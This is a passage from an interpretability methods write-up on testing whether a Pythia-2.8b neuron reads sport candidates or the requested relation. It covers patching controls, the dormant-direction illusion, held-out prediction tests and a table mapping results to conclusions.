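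The larger R is, the more the first part contains by chance. Twenty sports span 20 of the 2,560 dimensions in Pythia-2.8b, so they capture about 0.8% of a random vector's squared length, while two hundred countries capture about 8%. The researcher should therefore repeat the split with the same number of random directions, and again with the directions of the same number of unrelated words. If removing the directions of 20 unrelated words also lowered the pre-activation by 0.3, the effect would not be specific to sports.

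The experiment should treat the average of the attribute directions separately, because the model's vector for the relation may point the same way. If 0.2 of the 0.3 lies along this average, only the remaining 0.1 is clear evidence that the neuron reads candidates.

The remainder could include the direction for the word "sport" itself, which the researcher can separate out as a third part. It could also include candidates in another form, since the head in *Copy Suppression* seemed to detect predicted words partly by something other than their attribute directions. The researcher can look for such forms in the output of subject heads. Head 9 in layer 21 of Pythia-2.8b writes each athlete's own sport, so its average output for the players of each sport gives one more vector per sport to add to U. If the enlarged set still accounts for only about 0.3, the remainder is less likely to be a hidden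 list of candidates.

### Dormant directions

Instead of fixing the directions in advance, a researcher could search for the one that changes the neuron most when patched. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead. Patching from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length 1 gives

new value = value on B + (p_A − p_B) v

where p_A and p_B are how far the values on the two prompts extend along v. Take two perpendicular directions of length 1, D and E. The heads' output extends 2 along D on the sport prompt and 0 on the country prompt, but the neuron doesn't read D. The neuron does read E, but the output is 0 along E on both prompts. Patching D or E alone therefore has no effect on the neuron.

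If we now patch from the sport prompt into the country prompt along v = (D + E)/√2, p_A is √2 and p_B is 0, so the patch adds √2 × v = D + E. The neuron then receives an input of 1 along E, which it gets on neither prompt without the patch. The patch has activated a dormant direction, so v seems to carry a signal that these heads never send to the neuron.

Makelov and colleagues found this in a factual recall task and in the task from *Interpretability in the Wild*. In the latter, one direction in an MLP layer's activations seemed to encode the positions of names, although the layer contributed almost nothing to the answer. They acknowledge that the same mathematics can also describe a layer with two signals that normally cancel, in which case the patch would be changing a real signal and leaving the other alone. They consider this implausible because it would require a cancelling pair in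 nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

The content split is less exposed to the problem because its main directions come from the unembedding, not from a search. Makelov and colleagues also argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than patches to MLP activations. A simple check is to patch everything except v as well. It is a warning if this patch and the patch of v change the neuron's input by large amounts in opposite directions. In the example, patching everything except v adds D − E, which changes the input by −1 and exactly cancels the +1 from v.

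The signal for grammatical number in Pythia-1b passes this check. Yao and colleagues report that patching the whole head moved the model's preference 68% of the way to the other verb, patching one direction moved it 71%, and patching the other 255 dimensions moved it −3%.

### Changing which sports the heads write

Another test of content keeps the total boost to sports the same but distributes it differently among them. Suppose the relation heads raise tennis by 0.6, soccer by 0.5, golf by 0.1 and rugby by 0. Adding a suitable combination of the attribute directions changes these values to 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, keeping the total at 1.2.

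The neuron's activation should fall if its input weights match tennis and soccer, but hardly change if it reads the relation. The test can distinguish these cases even if the relation's vector coincides with the average candidate, because the change is perpendicular to that average.

A lack of response is harder to interpret, because a neuron that responds equally to all sports would not change its response to the swap, even if it depends only on the candidates. The researcher should try many rearrangements and compare the spread of pre-activations with the spread from equally large rearrangements among unrelated words.

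The opposite test changes the relation and keeps the candidates. It could compare "Lionel Messi was born in the country of" with "Lionel Messi lives in the country of". This pair is better than the two country relations that Chughtai and colleagues used, because the examples they give are landmarks for one relation and people for the other. If the countries' scores at END just before the neuron are similar on both prompts but a country-boosting neuron still responds differently, that would support the strong version of explicit relation use.

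### Tests on ordinary text

Interventions can create states that no text produces. Ordinary sentences avoid this, and some of them separate candidates from requests naturally.

| Text | If the neuron reads candidates | If it reads the word "sport" | If it reads the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tennis, golf and rugby were on, but she was tired of" | Active if heads write the sports at END | Inactive | Inactive |
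| "He wrote an essay on what sport meant to the people of" | Active only if heads write sports at END | Active | Inactive |
| "Serena Williams is one of the greatest players in the history of" | Follows how strongly heads write sports at END | Inactive | Active |
| "Michael Jordan, basketball; Tiger Woods, golf; Serena Williams," | Active if heads write the sports at END | Inactive | Active |

The first text lists sports but is not a prompt to name one. It is a fair test only if information about the sports reaches END, so the researcher has to check the sports' scores in the residual stream just before the neuron. If those scores are no higher than on an unrelated sentence, an inactive neuron does not help separate the hypotheses.

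The third text asks for a sport without using the word "sport". The fourth is a few-shot prompt, which shows the model some completed examples and then an incomplete one to finish. Chughtai and colleagues suggest few-shot prompts and paraphrases as future work on factual recall generally. The few-shot examples never state the relation, so a neuron that is active on this prompt can't depend on the word "sport". But they name two sports, which heads could copy to END, so this prompt also needs the content split. If the neuron stays active after the researcher removes the part of its input along the attribute directions, it is less likely that copied sports explain its activity.

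A neuron's inactivity on a new text is weak evidence if the last token has changed. Yao and colleagues report that their agreement circuit worked on several new sentence structures but failed when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb. They added the adverb to test whether the neurons at the final position depend on the kind of word there. For this reason, three of the four texts above end in "of". For the two texts that call for a sport, the researcher should also confirm that the model ranks a sport highly. If it doesn't, the model may not have processed the text as a request for a sport.

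### Predicting the activation on new prompts

Each test so far examines one difference. A final test measures how well each hypothesis predicts the neuron's activation on prompts not used in the earlier work.

Wang and colleagues provide a model for this. When GPT-2 Small has to name the recipient of a gift, one group of heads carries two signals about the name to avoid: which name it is and where it first appeared. The researchers built prompts on which the position signal was original or reversed, and the name signal was original, random or reversed. After patching the heads with outputs from all six combinations, they found that

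logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where a signal counts as 1 if original, 0 if random and −1 if reversed. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. The two signals almost always go together in ordinary sentences, and the experiment could weigh them only because the constructed prompts pulled them apart.

For a boosting neuron, the two signals are the strength of the candidates at END and whether the text asks for a sport. The researcher fits one prediction from each signal on half of the prompts, then calculates on the other half

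share explained = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − mean)²

Invented results for four new prompts show why their selection matters.

| New prompt | Actual activation | Predicted from candidates | Predicted from the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a sport in the usual wording | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Lists sports without asking for one | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Asks for a sport, but heads write few candidates | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
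| Asks for a country | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The candidates explain 34% of the variation and the relation explains 98%. With only the first and last prompts, each would explain 98%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their own measure, which divides the unexplained effect by the total effect. When the total is very large, even a poor hypothesis scores close to 100%.

They also show why it is worth testing a whole explanation at once. In a small attention-only model, they tested a standard account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Three parts of the account explained 64%, 49% and 53% of the effect when tested separately, but only 28% when tested together. A test of an explanation for a boosting neuron should likewise cover both its route and its content. The researcher would keep only the signal specified in the explanation,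 take every other input from the country prompt and measure how much of the neuron's activation remains.

A signal can predict a neuron's activation without causing it, because the true cause could be something else that varies with the signal. Fitting both signals together shows how much each improves the prediction beyond what the other provides. If neither explains much of the activation, the neuron probably responds to something that both hypotheses leave out.

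### From results to conclusions

In the table, "most" means more than half. The route test applies this threshold to the difference in pre-activation between the sport and country prompts, and the content split applies it to the driving heads' contribution. The researcher should fix both thresholds before running the experiments.

| Route test | Content tests | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Relation heads supply most | Most lies along what distinguishes the candidates, and the neuron responds to swaps between sports | Direct composition, with candidates as the content |
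| Relation heads supply most | Most lies in the remainder, and the neuron is active on requests that don't use the word "sport" | Direct composition and explicit relation use are both true |
| Relation heads supply most | Most lies in the remainder, but the neuron is active only when the word "sport" appears | Direct composition, with a response to the noun and not to the relation more generally |
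| Other heads supply most | The neuron follows the candidates | Neither hypothesis is true |
| Other heads supply most | The neuron follows the request, even when few candidates are present | Only explicit relation use is true |
| Relation heads matter only when earlier neurons are free to change | Any | Not direct composition; repeat the tests on the earlier neurons |
| No group of components supplies most | Any | Mixed route; report each group's share |
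| Any | Most lies along the average candidate, and swaps have no effect | Undecided, because the relation and its candidates may share a direction |
| Any | The two parts make large contributions with opposite signs | Undecided, because the patch may have activated a dormant direction |
| Matched neurons respond as strongly as boosting neurons | Any | Undecided, because the effect isn't specific to boosting |
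| Any | The neuron is inactive on new texts, but the model doesn't rank a sport highly there | Undecided, because the model may not have recognised the request |
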